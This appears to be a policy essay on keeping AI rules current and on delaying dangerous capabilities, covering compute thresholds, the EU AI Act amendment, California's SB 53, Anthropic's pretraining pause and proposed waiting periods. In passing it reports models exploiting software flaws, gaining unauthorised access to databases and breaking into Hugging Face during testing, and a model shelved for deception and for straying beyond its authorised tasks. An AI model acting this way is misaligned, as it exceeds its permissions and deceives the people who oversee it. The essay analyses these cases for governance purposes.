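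Ability tests come closest to measuring the danger, so better algorithms do not make them obsolete in the same way. They have the weaknesses described in the section on testing, and their results arrive only after training. If a developer learns only then that a rule applied, a regulator can't expect it to have kept special records of its training data. Thresholds based on use can be applied only later still, and a company that publishes a model's weights may never know how many people run it.

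| Basis for the threshold | When a developer knows it is covered | How the threshold ages |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Misses more able models each year, while covering more models far from the frontier |
| Distance from the frontier | After comparing finished models | Moves by itself, and drops older models that may still be dangerous |
| Training cost | Before training | Like compute, but faster as chips get cheaper |
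| Company size | Before training | Depends on the company's growth, not on its models |
| Ability tests | After training | Lasts until models exhaust the test or developers learn to pass it |
| Number of users | After release | Covers more models as AI use spreads |

### How the EU can change its AI Act

The AI Act combines several of these approaches. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. A model above the 10^25 threshold is presumed to belong to this group, but its developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the Commission can consider the size of the training data, test results and reach, including whether the model has at least 10,000 registered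 business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a risky model below the threshold.

As passed in 2024, the Act also lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, which amends limited parts of a law without requiring a new one. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, have three months to object and can extend that to six. If the compute needed for an ability halves every eight months, it falls by about 40% during a six-month wait. The Commission would therefore do better to set the new threshold for the middle of the period it expects it to last, rather than for the day it starts drafting.

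The Act does not specify whether the compute threshold should be raised or lowered. It requires the Commission to take account of better algorithms, which is a reason to lower it. But the definition of systemic risk refers to the most advanced models, and as these improve, a model trained with 10^25 floating-point operations falls further behind them, which is a reason to raise it.

The original Act also required the Commission to examine the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and credit decisions, every year. It was to report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The first substantive amendment came three years before that report was due. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records that the Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025 and that it appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July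 2026. The amendment took about eight months to pass, compared with more than three years for the original Act.

The amendment mainly postponed compliance deadlines. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have to comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is now 2 August 2028, a year later than before. Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The stated reason in the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) is to make sure the necessary standards and support are in place first.

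The delay shows how late technical standards can hold up legal duties. The Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms and relies on standards for much of the detail. Without those standards, companies would have had to guess what compliance meant. Setting a date for the duties did not ensure that the standards would be ready by then.

The EU's AI amendment did more than postpone duties. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent information site, lists eleven changes, including two new banned practices, and says that nothing already in force was rolled back. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the amendment as a general pause in regulation.

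The Commission also gained new ways to adjust the rules by itself. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the Commission can limit the Act's application where industry-specific laws already contain similar requirements. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, but the Commission can add requirements for high-risk AI through the separate law on machines. These powers make it faster to tighten or loosen the rules, so their effect depends on how each Commission uses them.

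### The Code of Practice

Developers of the most powerful models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, signatories agree to write a framework that divides serious risks into tiers, and to review it at least once a year. They must review it sooner if they have good reason to think it has become inadequate, for example after a serious incident or a major change in how they develop models.

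Signatories also have to estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability for each date, and they have to explain their assumptions. This way, safety doesn't depend on a single predicted date. A company with a range can use its early end to decide when to start building safeguards, as described in the section on planning horizons.

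The estimate could also help the regulator update the code. If several developers expect to pass their highest tier within a year, officials know they need to examine the next tier's safeguards soon. However, companies can satisfy the requirement with weak estimates, and the code has no penalty for wrong forecasts. The regulator could compare each company's past estimates with what happened and ask for better reasons from companies whose estimates were repeatedly too late.

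### California's yearly advice

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. If a developer makes an important change between reviews, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

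By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law applies, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can check it. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended much the same three considerations. They had also cautioned that it should be possible to change a threshold's unit of measurement as well as its value, and the department can suggest this.

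California's department can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. Unlike California, the EU has no fixed yearly review of its compute threshold, but the Commission has the power to change it.

| Rule | Regular review | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | None fixed; the Commission acts when necessary | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
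| EU AI Act as a whole | By August 2029, then every four years | Parliament and the Council |
| Company frameworks under the EU code | At least yearly | The company |
| California's definitions | Yearly advice from January 2027 | The state legislature |
| Company frameworks in California | At least yearly | The company, which must publish its reasons |

Under the $500 million revenue threshold, a company like DeepSeek in 2025 could build a frontier model in California and avoid the heavier duties. The legislature probably accepted this gap to protect start-ups. The threshold does well on two of the department's three questions because revenue is easy to check and companies know it in advance, but revenue is a poor measure of danger.

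*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma behind California's law. Policymakers who respond to AI too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. California therefore starts by collecting evidence. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose them, and government bodies check what the companies claim. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

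This approach makes later laws better informed but can't speed them up. Singer and colleagues note that in SB 53's first year, models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The law produces information about such incidents but doesn't prevent the next one. The law works best if the legislature is ready to act on what it learns, which the yearly report encourages but does not require.

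### The slower rhythm of guidance

When NIST published its AI framework in January 2023, it set out how the document would be updated. A two-part version number distinguishes major revisions from minor ones, and a table is to record the date and content of every change. A review with formal input from the AI community is due by 2028. NIST also promised to review and incorporate comments on the Playbook, a companion document with practical suggestions, every six months.

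Almost four years later, NIST still offers version 1.0 for download while it works on a replacement. It has adapted the framework mainly by adding profiles, such as the one for generative AI. A profile can add detail for a new technology without forcing every user of the main framework to start again. In its roadmap, NIST also calls for evidence on how well the framework works in practice, which would inform revisions.

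The current revision of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework began with an instruction from the White House. NIST (2026) listed the revision in a March presentation alongside other tasks from the AI Action Plan, such as evaluating Chinese models and writing standards for high-security data centres. The instruction to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion affects the framework's structure as well as its wording, because one of its 19 categories, under the Govern function, concerns diversity in the teams that manage AI risk. The instruction does not prevent NIST from also adding guidance on capabilities that arrive early.

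Other standards also change slowly. ISO published ISO/IEC 42001, its main standard for managing AI, in December 2023. It usually reviews standards every five years, so the first routine review would fall around the end of 2028. Barrett and colleagues noted that NIST had updated its Cybersecurity Framework in 2018, after four years, and planned another update for 2022. That update, version 2.0, came out in 2024, ten years after the original.

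The next table shows how far the compute needed for a fixed ability would fall over each period if the eight-month halving time held throughout.

| Document and period | Length | Fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| NIST Playbook, between comment reviews | 6 months | 1.7-fold |
| Company frameworks in California and under the EU code | 1 year | 2.8-fold |
| EU AI Act, between full reviews | 4 years | 64-fold |
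| ISO standards, between reviews | 5 years | 181-fold |
| NIST AI framework, release to latest date for formal review | 6 years | 512-fold |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework, version 1.0 to 2.0 | 10 years | About 33,000-fold |

The last rows show why a document revised every five or ten years should not include numbers tied to present technology, but they are not forecasts. Much of NIST's framework is still usable because most of it contains no such numbers.

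### Barrett and colleagues' ten-year test

Barrett and colleagues made durability a criterion for their own draft guidance, using the ten-year period from the section on planning horizons. If a draft seemed unlikely to stay usable that long, or failed any of their other criteria, they recommended leaving the issue for a later version or a supplement.

Advice on procedure tends to remain applicable as models change. For example, the instruction to look for possible misuses at every major stage of a system's life, and again at least once a year, will apply to a 2032 model as well as it did to GPT-3. The suggested limit of about three times the previous model's training compute went into the material for a later profile, where authors could adjust it more easily.

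The group's criteria also conflicted, because drafts had to rest on specific practices and sources that readers could look up, and these go out of date. For instance, to help developers identify unacceptable uses, Barrett and colleagues pointed to OpenAI's 2020 rules for GPT-3. The advice to define unacceptable uses still applies, but a developer in 2026 would learn little from rules written for that model. Writers can avoid this problem by keeping examples in an online annex that an editor updates, while the main text stays the same.

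Very vague advice could also pass the ten-year test, because Barrett and colleagues used the test to avoid harm from old guidance, and nobody could misuse advice that vague. Their separate requirement for clear, usable steps guards against this. An author can check both by asking what a user would do differently after reading the text, and whether doing so would still make sense if AI were far more capable.

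UC Berkeley later published a profile for general-purpose AI, the kind of supplement the group had proposed. Version 1.0 came out in November 2023 and version 1.1 in January 2025. The profile can name particular tests and types of model because the university team revises it much more often than NIST revises its framework. But it is voluntary, and the team needs funding and staff to keep it current. A government that relied on such a profile would need to make sure someone paid for the next version.

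### Reviewing by date or by event

If a review is due on a fixed date, everyone can see when it is late. A review set off by a trigger responds to the speed of progress, but only if somebody is watching for the trigger. Suppose a regulator agrees to reconsider its compute threshold when a model trained with a quarter of the threshold compute matches the weakest models the threshold originally covered. If the compute needed to match those models halves every eight months, that happens after 16 months. If it halves every 2.7 months, that happens after a little over five. If the regulator reviewed the threshold only every two years, the compute needed would fall 8-fold between reviews in the slower case and about 500-fold in the faster one.

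Brundage and colleagues combine the two methods in their proposal for auditing AI companies. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, at regular intervals. A new model or a serious incident would prompt an extra review. Software would continuously monitor details that can change within days, such as a system's configuration. Each conclusion would state its assumptions and expire automatically if one of them stopped being true.

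When legislators set a threshold, they could publish the halving time they assumed. If later measurements contradicted that assumption, the threshold would remain in force, but the agency would have to justify keeping it. Letting the threshold lapse immediately would be risky because companies could dispute the measurements to gain a period without any rule.

Regulators also need a way to learn about harmful incidents. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a reporting system similar to those for aircraft and vaccines. Developers would have to report certain incidents, and users could report others voluntarily. Officials would start with a short list of reportable harms and expand it as they learned from the reports. Because the list covers harms, officials would not need to predict which capabilities will cause them.

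A reporting system is a late trigger, because something has usually gone wrong by the time a report arrives. It may also miss many incidents. Bommasani and colleagues cite low reporting rates for vaccine reactions, even where the law requires reports. They also cite an estimate that the US system of mandatory cyber-incident reports will cost billions of dollars to run over ten years, though they think the benefits probably far exceed that cost. For a rare catastrophe, a regulator would also need triggers based on capability tests, since the first report could come too late.

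### Principles or detailed rules

A principle such as "keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low" rarely needs updating, because companies must work out what it requires as technology changes. But someone has to judge whether they got it right. Bommasani and colleagues cite New York's experience with an earlier AI policy to warn that a rule may achieve little if companies decide for themselves whether it applies. Compliance with detailed rules is easier to check, and a small company can see exactly what to do, but such rules need much more updating.

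The EU's rules for high-risk AI show that laws based on general principles also need upkeep. Companies could not confidently apply the general requirements without detailed standards, so the principles remained in place but putting them into practice stalled. The legislature can reduce this problem by setting a temporary test that applies until the standards are ready. Until then, a hospital buying an AI system could, for example, be required to compare the system's error rate with that of current staff and keep the records.

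A workable division is to put the purpose, the duties and the regulator's powers in the law, and the numbers and test methods in a schedule that an agency can change. Legislators should also specify in the law which direction of change serves its purpose. Otherwise an agency could use a power meant for technical updates to decide how much risk the public must accept, which is a choice for elected representatives.

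### The cost of revising often

Revision takes work from officials and from every company that has to adapt. A simple model can help decide how often it is worthwhile. Let K be the total cost of one revision, and suppose that the yearly cost of an ageing rule starts at zero after each revision and then rises by a every year. If revisions come every T years, the average yearly cost is

K/T + aT/2

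which is lowest when

T = √(2K/a)

The table uses invented values of K. It assumes that a is £10 million at the present pace of progress and doubles if the pace doubles.

| Text | Cost of one revision | Best interval now | Best interval if progress doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | £80 million | 4 years | 2.8 years |
| Agency regulation | £20 million | 2 years | 1.4 years |
| Technical guidance | £1.25 million | 6 months | 4.2 months |

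Because of the square root, a fourfold speed-up in progress would only halve the best interval between revisions. The effort required for each revision matters just as much, which supports moving numbers into texts that are easy to change. The model assumes that rules go out of date gradually, but a sudden jump in capability can make a rule obsolete at once.

Part of K is the uncertainty that companies face. The EU's amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems. Parliament's vote in June had made the amendment likely, but a careful company still had to prepare for August. Companies that waited saved money and may doubt the next deadline.

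Each revision also gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rules. Companies know more about their models than officials do, and the pool of outside experts is small. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has moved to California's emergency services office. Such moves are common in a new field and don't show that anyone's advice was biased, but they mean that an agency revising its rules may have few experts to consult who have no connection to the companies.

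The same model can include the risk that a revision weakens the rule. If each revision has a one-in-four chance of producing a worse rule that costs £80 million, this risk adds an average of £20 million to K. For an agency regulation, that doubles K and lengthens the best interval between revisions from 2 years to 2.8. A legislature that expects heavy lobbying therefore has a reason to revise less often, but not to stop revising.

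The record so far is mixed. The White House directed NIST's revision towards political aims that have little to do with new capabilities. The EU delayed important duties, for a practical reason, but also added two bans. Outdated rules also harm both sides. A compute threshold that nobody updates can leave a dangerous model uncovered while placing the full burden on a harmless one that a less efficient developer trained with more compute.

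Agencies can make revision less disruptive by giving notice and limiting how far a threshold can move at once. Suppose a law let an agency lower a compute threshold by no more than a factor of four each year. Companies could plan around that limit. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every eight months, the threshold would have to fall by a factor of 2.8 a year, which the limit would allow. If it halved every 2.7 months, the factor would be over 20, and the agency would need either an emergency power or a test that did not depend on compute.

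## Buying time when preparation falls behind

A regulator can revise its rules on schedule and still find that a safeguard will arrive months after the danger. Suppose work on the safeguard starts at time s and takes a time L. A developer first has a model with the dangerous capability at time A, and the people who would misuse it get access after a further time B. The safeguard is ready before the harm if

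s + L ≤ A + B

Suppose a country's hospitals need twelve months, starting now, to protect their software against attacks by AI agents. Officials expect the first model capable of such attacks in five months, and expect criminals to have one four months after that. The hospitals will be three months late. They can work faster (a smaller L), or developers can postpone the capability (a larger A) or delay its spread (a larger B). A combination also works if the changes add up to three months.

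Limiting a model's spread helps only when an outsider would need the model to cause the harm. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was still in testing, so B was zero and no restriction on its release would have prevented the attack.

### Building the safeguard faster

Speeding up one stage of a project leaves the other stages as long as before. Suppose the hospitals need twelve months: four to pass a law that lets officials order repairs, three to find money and hire staff, and five to do the technical work. If AI agents did the technical work three times as fast, the hospitals would save a little over three months. If parliament had already passed the law and set aside a fund, and officials kept a list of specialists on call, the hospitals would save seven months. With both changes, they would finish in under two months.

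Governments have a strong reason to prepare emergency powers, funds and staff in advance, but such powers can be abused. Legislators can reduce this danger by naming the events that activate the powers, setting an expiry date and letting courts review their use.

AI has already shortened some technical work, including Anthropic's search for ways around its own filters. Repairs are harder to speed up. A hospital, for example, has to test each software update and may have to switch off equipment to install it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) therefore considers how society can limit the damage from harmful use, as well as how it can make such use harder or less likely to succeed. For attacks on infrastructure, its examples include AI-assisted cyber defence, spare capacity and plans for rapid repair.

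A company can also move computing power into safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, built an economic model of a developer that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. In the main case, moving chips from customers to safety research early on cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger started lower. The best rule that also took chips from capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on how much an hour of computing improves safety, which nobody has measured.

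### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic tried to postpone the capability itself. It put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. The company's chief executive announced the delay, along with other measures, in an essay on 30 November 2026 (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), less than three weeks after the company disclosed that it had met its research threshold.

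Anthropic paused pretraining mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 staff were moving to safety and security work, including several senior leaders of capability research.

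As its second measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and said the period might grow.

Six weeks is short compared with some of the work Anthropic has planned. Its programme to harden its systems against theft, for example, runs until July 2027.

### How six weeks becomes two or three days

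Amodei described a six-week delay as "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), though it thought its model slightly underestimated the effect. The two judgements are compatible because Amodei was comparing Anthropic with its competitors, while the project was estimating when dangerous capabilities would arrive.

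The modelled effect is small because research continues during the six weeks. Staff and existing models keep improving algorithms, and chips that would have trained the new model can run experiments. The January run then starts with better methods than the November run would have had. Anthropic mainly loses six weeks of research help from the new model.

A simplified calculation shows how weeks shrink to days. If the new model would make research k times as fast as the current one does, going without it for 42 days postpones later milestones by

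42 × (1 − 1/k) days

If the new model made research 6% faster (k = 1.06, an invented figure), the delay would set research back by 2.4 days. If the model doubled the speed of research, the same delay would set it back by 21 days. A pause of fixed length therefore gives more time to prepare when each new model contributes more to research.

The 14-day wait has a larger modelled effect because it applies to every new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the wait in place while AI was speeding up its own development, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

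Olle Häggström, a critic of Anthropic, made a cruder estimate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He multiplied a 14-day wait by six more generations of models to get a total delay of 84 days. He considered this hopelessly inadequate, even assuming that research stops completely during each wait.

### The proposed speed limit

Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait on the whole industry. For an initial 60 to 90 days, no company could use a significantly more capable frontier model to make later models more capable, and a qualified agency could extend the period. This is meant to prevent AI from building its successors without human understanding. The same law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company who have roughly the same access as employees. Amodei also wants states to be free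 to pass stricter rules in most areas, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

A legally required waiting period needs a clear starting point. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that a developer file a hash (a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights) with an auditor. The waiting period would start that day, and until it ended staff could use that version only for safety testing, though they could continue training it. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to counter a model already causing damage. Someone would still have to judge whether a model was capable enough for the rule to apply.

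Another proposal, Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), would cap capability research at 15% of a company's compute. They roughly estimate that this would give an extra year to prepare if it began in January 2027. Each company would log every job on its chips, classify it and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. In their example, a company that spends 64% of its compute on capability research cuts that to 19% and moves most of the freed compute to serving customers.

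The next table lists the modelled effects. The figures for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
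| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on compute for capability research | Runaway self-improvement | About a year |

The AI Futures Project built the takeoff model behind the waiting-period estimates and also published the cap estimate, so the rows are not independent of each other. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high, and the 60- to 90-day figures rest on the generous assumption that the wait covers every small improvement from January 2027. The ranking is more believable than the exact numbers, because measures that slow research continuously should buy more time than a single delayed start.

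*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) recommends using both measures if politics allows. A compute cap slows research immediately, while a deployment lag has more of its effect later, when companies would rely more heavily on their newest models.

### The model OpenAI shelved

Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

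GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited about a month longer for a new model. OpenAI said the replacement scored about the same as the older GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests.

The decision kept a model with known faults from the public, as a release standard is meant to do. But OpenAI had already trained the model, so the decision delayed access to its abilities (B) more than it delayed their first appearance (A).

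### The adaptation buffer

In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner gave the name "adaptation buffer" to the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Toner argued that governments should use this time to prepare, because they can't prevent the spread forever.

The buffer ends partly because training gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3 used.

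The buffer can also end by accident. Meta's Llama model leaked onto the internet a week after the company offered it to researchers on request.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, matter most for misuse because users can remove the safeguards cheaply. The best ones are Chinese, so the American lead over China is a rough measure of how long defenders have before open-weight models match a new American capability. Amodei says that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at a few months. A defence that takes a year to build would therefore probably be late if work began only when the capability appeared. The lead in a single skill, such as hacking, may differ from the overall one.

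### Two months with Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged to be a leap in hacking ability, to allow more time for preparation. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could use it to secure their software.

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Defenders in the programme had a head start of about two months on the public, and longer on criminals who could not get past the safeguards. Michael Parekh, who writes a newsletter on AI, says the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days that June (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*), which may have given defenders slightly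 longer.

It is hard to tell how much the two months achieved. In June, a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Defenders need to find flaws before they can repair them, so the model may have helped them less than its attack results suggested. A planner who had relied on the trend lost about seven months of warning, and the restricted release made up for about two of those months.

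The benefit also depended on who was in the programme. A small hospital outside it benefited only if its software suppliers were in the programme, fixed the flaws and sent out updates, and the hospital installed them. Anthropic also could not control its rivals, and that spring OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the AI Security Institute's small simulated network as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had.

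Anthropic is holding back models again. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models. Constantin writes that the pause will last until Anthropic's misuse filters improve.

### If rivals keep going

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes an earlier company statement that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider discussion that is missing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that if AI has an 80% chance of going well when a careful company leads and a 60% chance when a careless one does, the careful company should not drop out.

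Häggström rejects this, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. The two sides disagree partly about whether stopping would persuade others to stop. No developer has tried stopping on a large enough scale to find out.

Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times China's AI computing power. A leading American company may have 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which could make its research about 1.9 times as fast. If the American company stopped completely for six weeks, it could regain the lost ground about seven weeks after resuming (6 ÷ 0.9). This argument depends on export controls continuing to limit China's supply of chips.

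Slower American progress would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to learn from or steal (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Racing causes delays too. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

Coordinated action deals with the problem more directly, because no developer falls behind its rivals if all of them slow down equally. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all publicly supported Amodei's first call to slow down within a day of his making it in September, though Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia had objected to the idea. OpenAI's chief scientist later proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Before passing each limit, developers would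 have to reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied by publishing the company's loss curve (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), but warned that loss doesn't measure what a model later learns through reinforcement learning. Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never used the letter Z would have an infinitely bad score but could still be extremely capable. They support the limits anyway, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance.

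The more time safety work needs, the broader coordination has to be. Amodei thinks careful work can make the risks very small, and that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland expects safety to need many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a deal with China.

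### When the delay ends

A pause in training can be followed by a sudden jump in effective compute. If a law stops companies from training larger models for a year, they can still buy chips and improve algorithms. Suppose that by the end of the year, their chips allow four times as much training compute and their algorithms are three times as efficient. The first model trained after the pause could then have twelve times the effective compute of the last one trained before it, twice the increase that a sixfold safety margin covers.

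Larsen and colleagues call this stored-up progress an overhang and say that almost every way of slowing AI creates one. They argue that an overhang makes a delay harmful only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained. A regulator can also lift the limit gradually. In the example, developers could spread the twelvefold increase over four steps, each at most a doubling, with a full round of tests after every step. Limiting research on algorithms would keep the overhang smaller in the first place, but inspectors would find compliance hard to verify.

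### What people lose by waiting

If AI would have found a cure sooner, some people will die because of a delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the Anthropic chief executive recalls his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but argues for slowing down because progress would still seem fast. *The Pacing of the Frontier* makes the related point that most supporters of pacing want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents expect, but want to avoid a sudden acceleration far beyond that.

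The benefits lost by slowing AI depend on which measure a government uses. A cap on capability research leaves existing models in use and can free more chips for doctors and scientists. Restricting access is less targeted, and Bernardi and colleagues note that withholding knowledge of viruses from a model could hinder disease researchers as well as terrorists. A measure that delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days probably delays the benefits by about the same amount.

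### Time that nobody uses

Extra time helps only if the safeguards progress during it, as the UK found after its pandemic exercises. Progress may be especially hard in safety research, because researchers need capable models to study. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that before GPT-3 researchers had little to work on except theory and toy experiments, and warns that a pause could put them back in that position.

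That comparison is weaker now because a pause in 2026 would leave researchers with models that can do a week's work and that show deception and other faults in tests. Researchers could learn a lot from these models before anyone trained stronger ones, although some faults may appear only in the stronger models.

Anthropic moved staff when it announced its delay, which suggests it intends to use the time. But it will judge for itself in January whether it has done enough. It could publish a short list of the security and alignment work it must finish before pretraining starts, and let the evaluators who already work inside the company report on each item.
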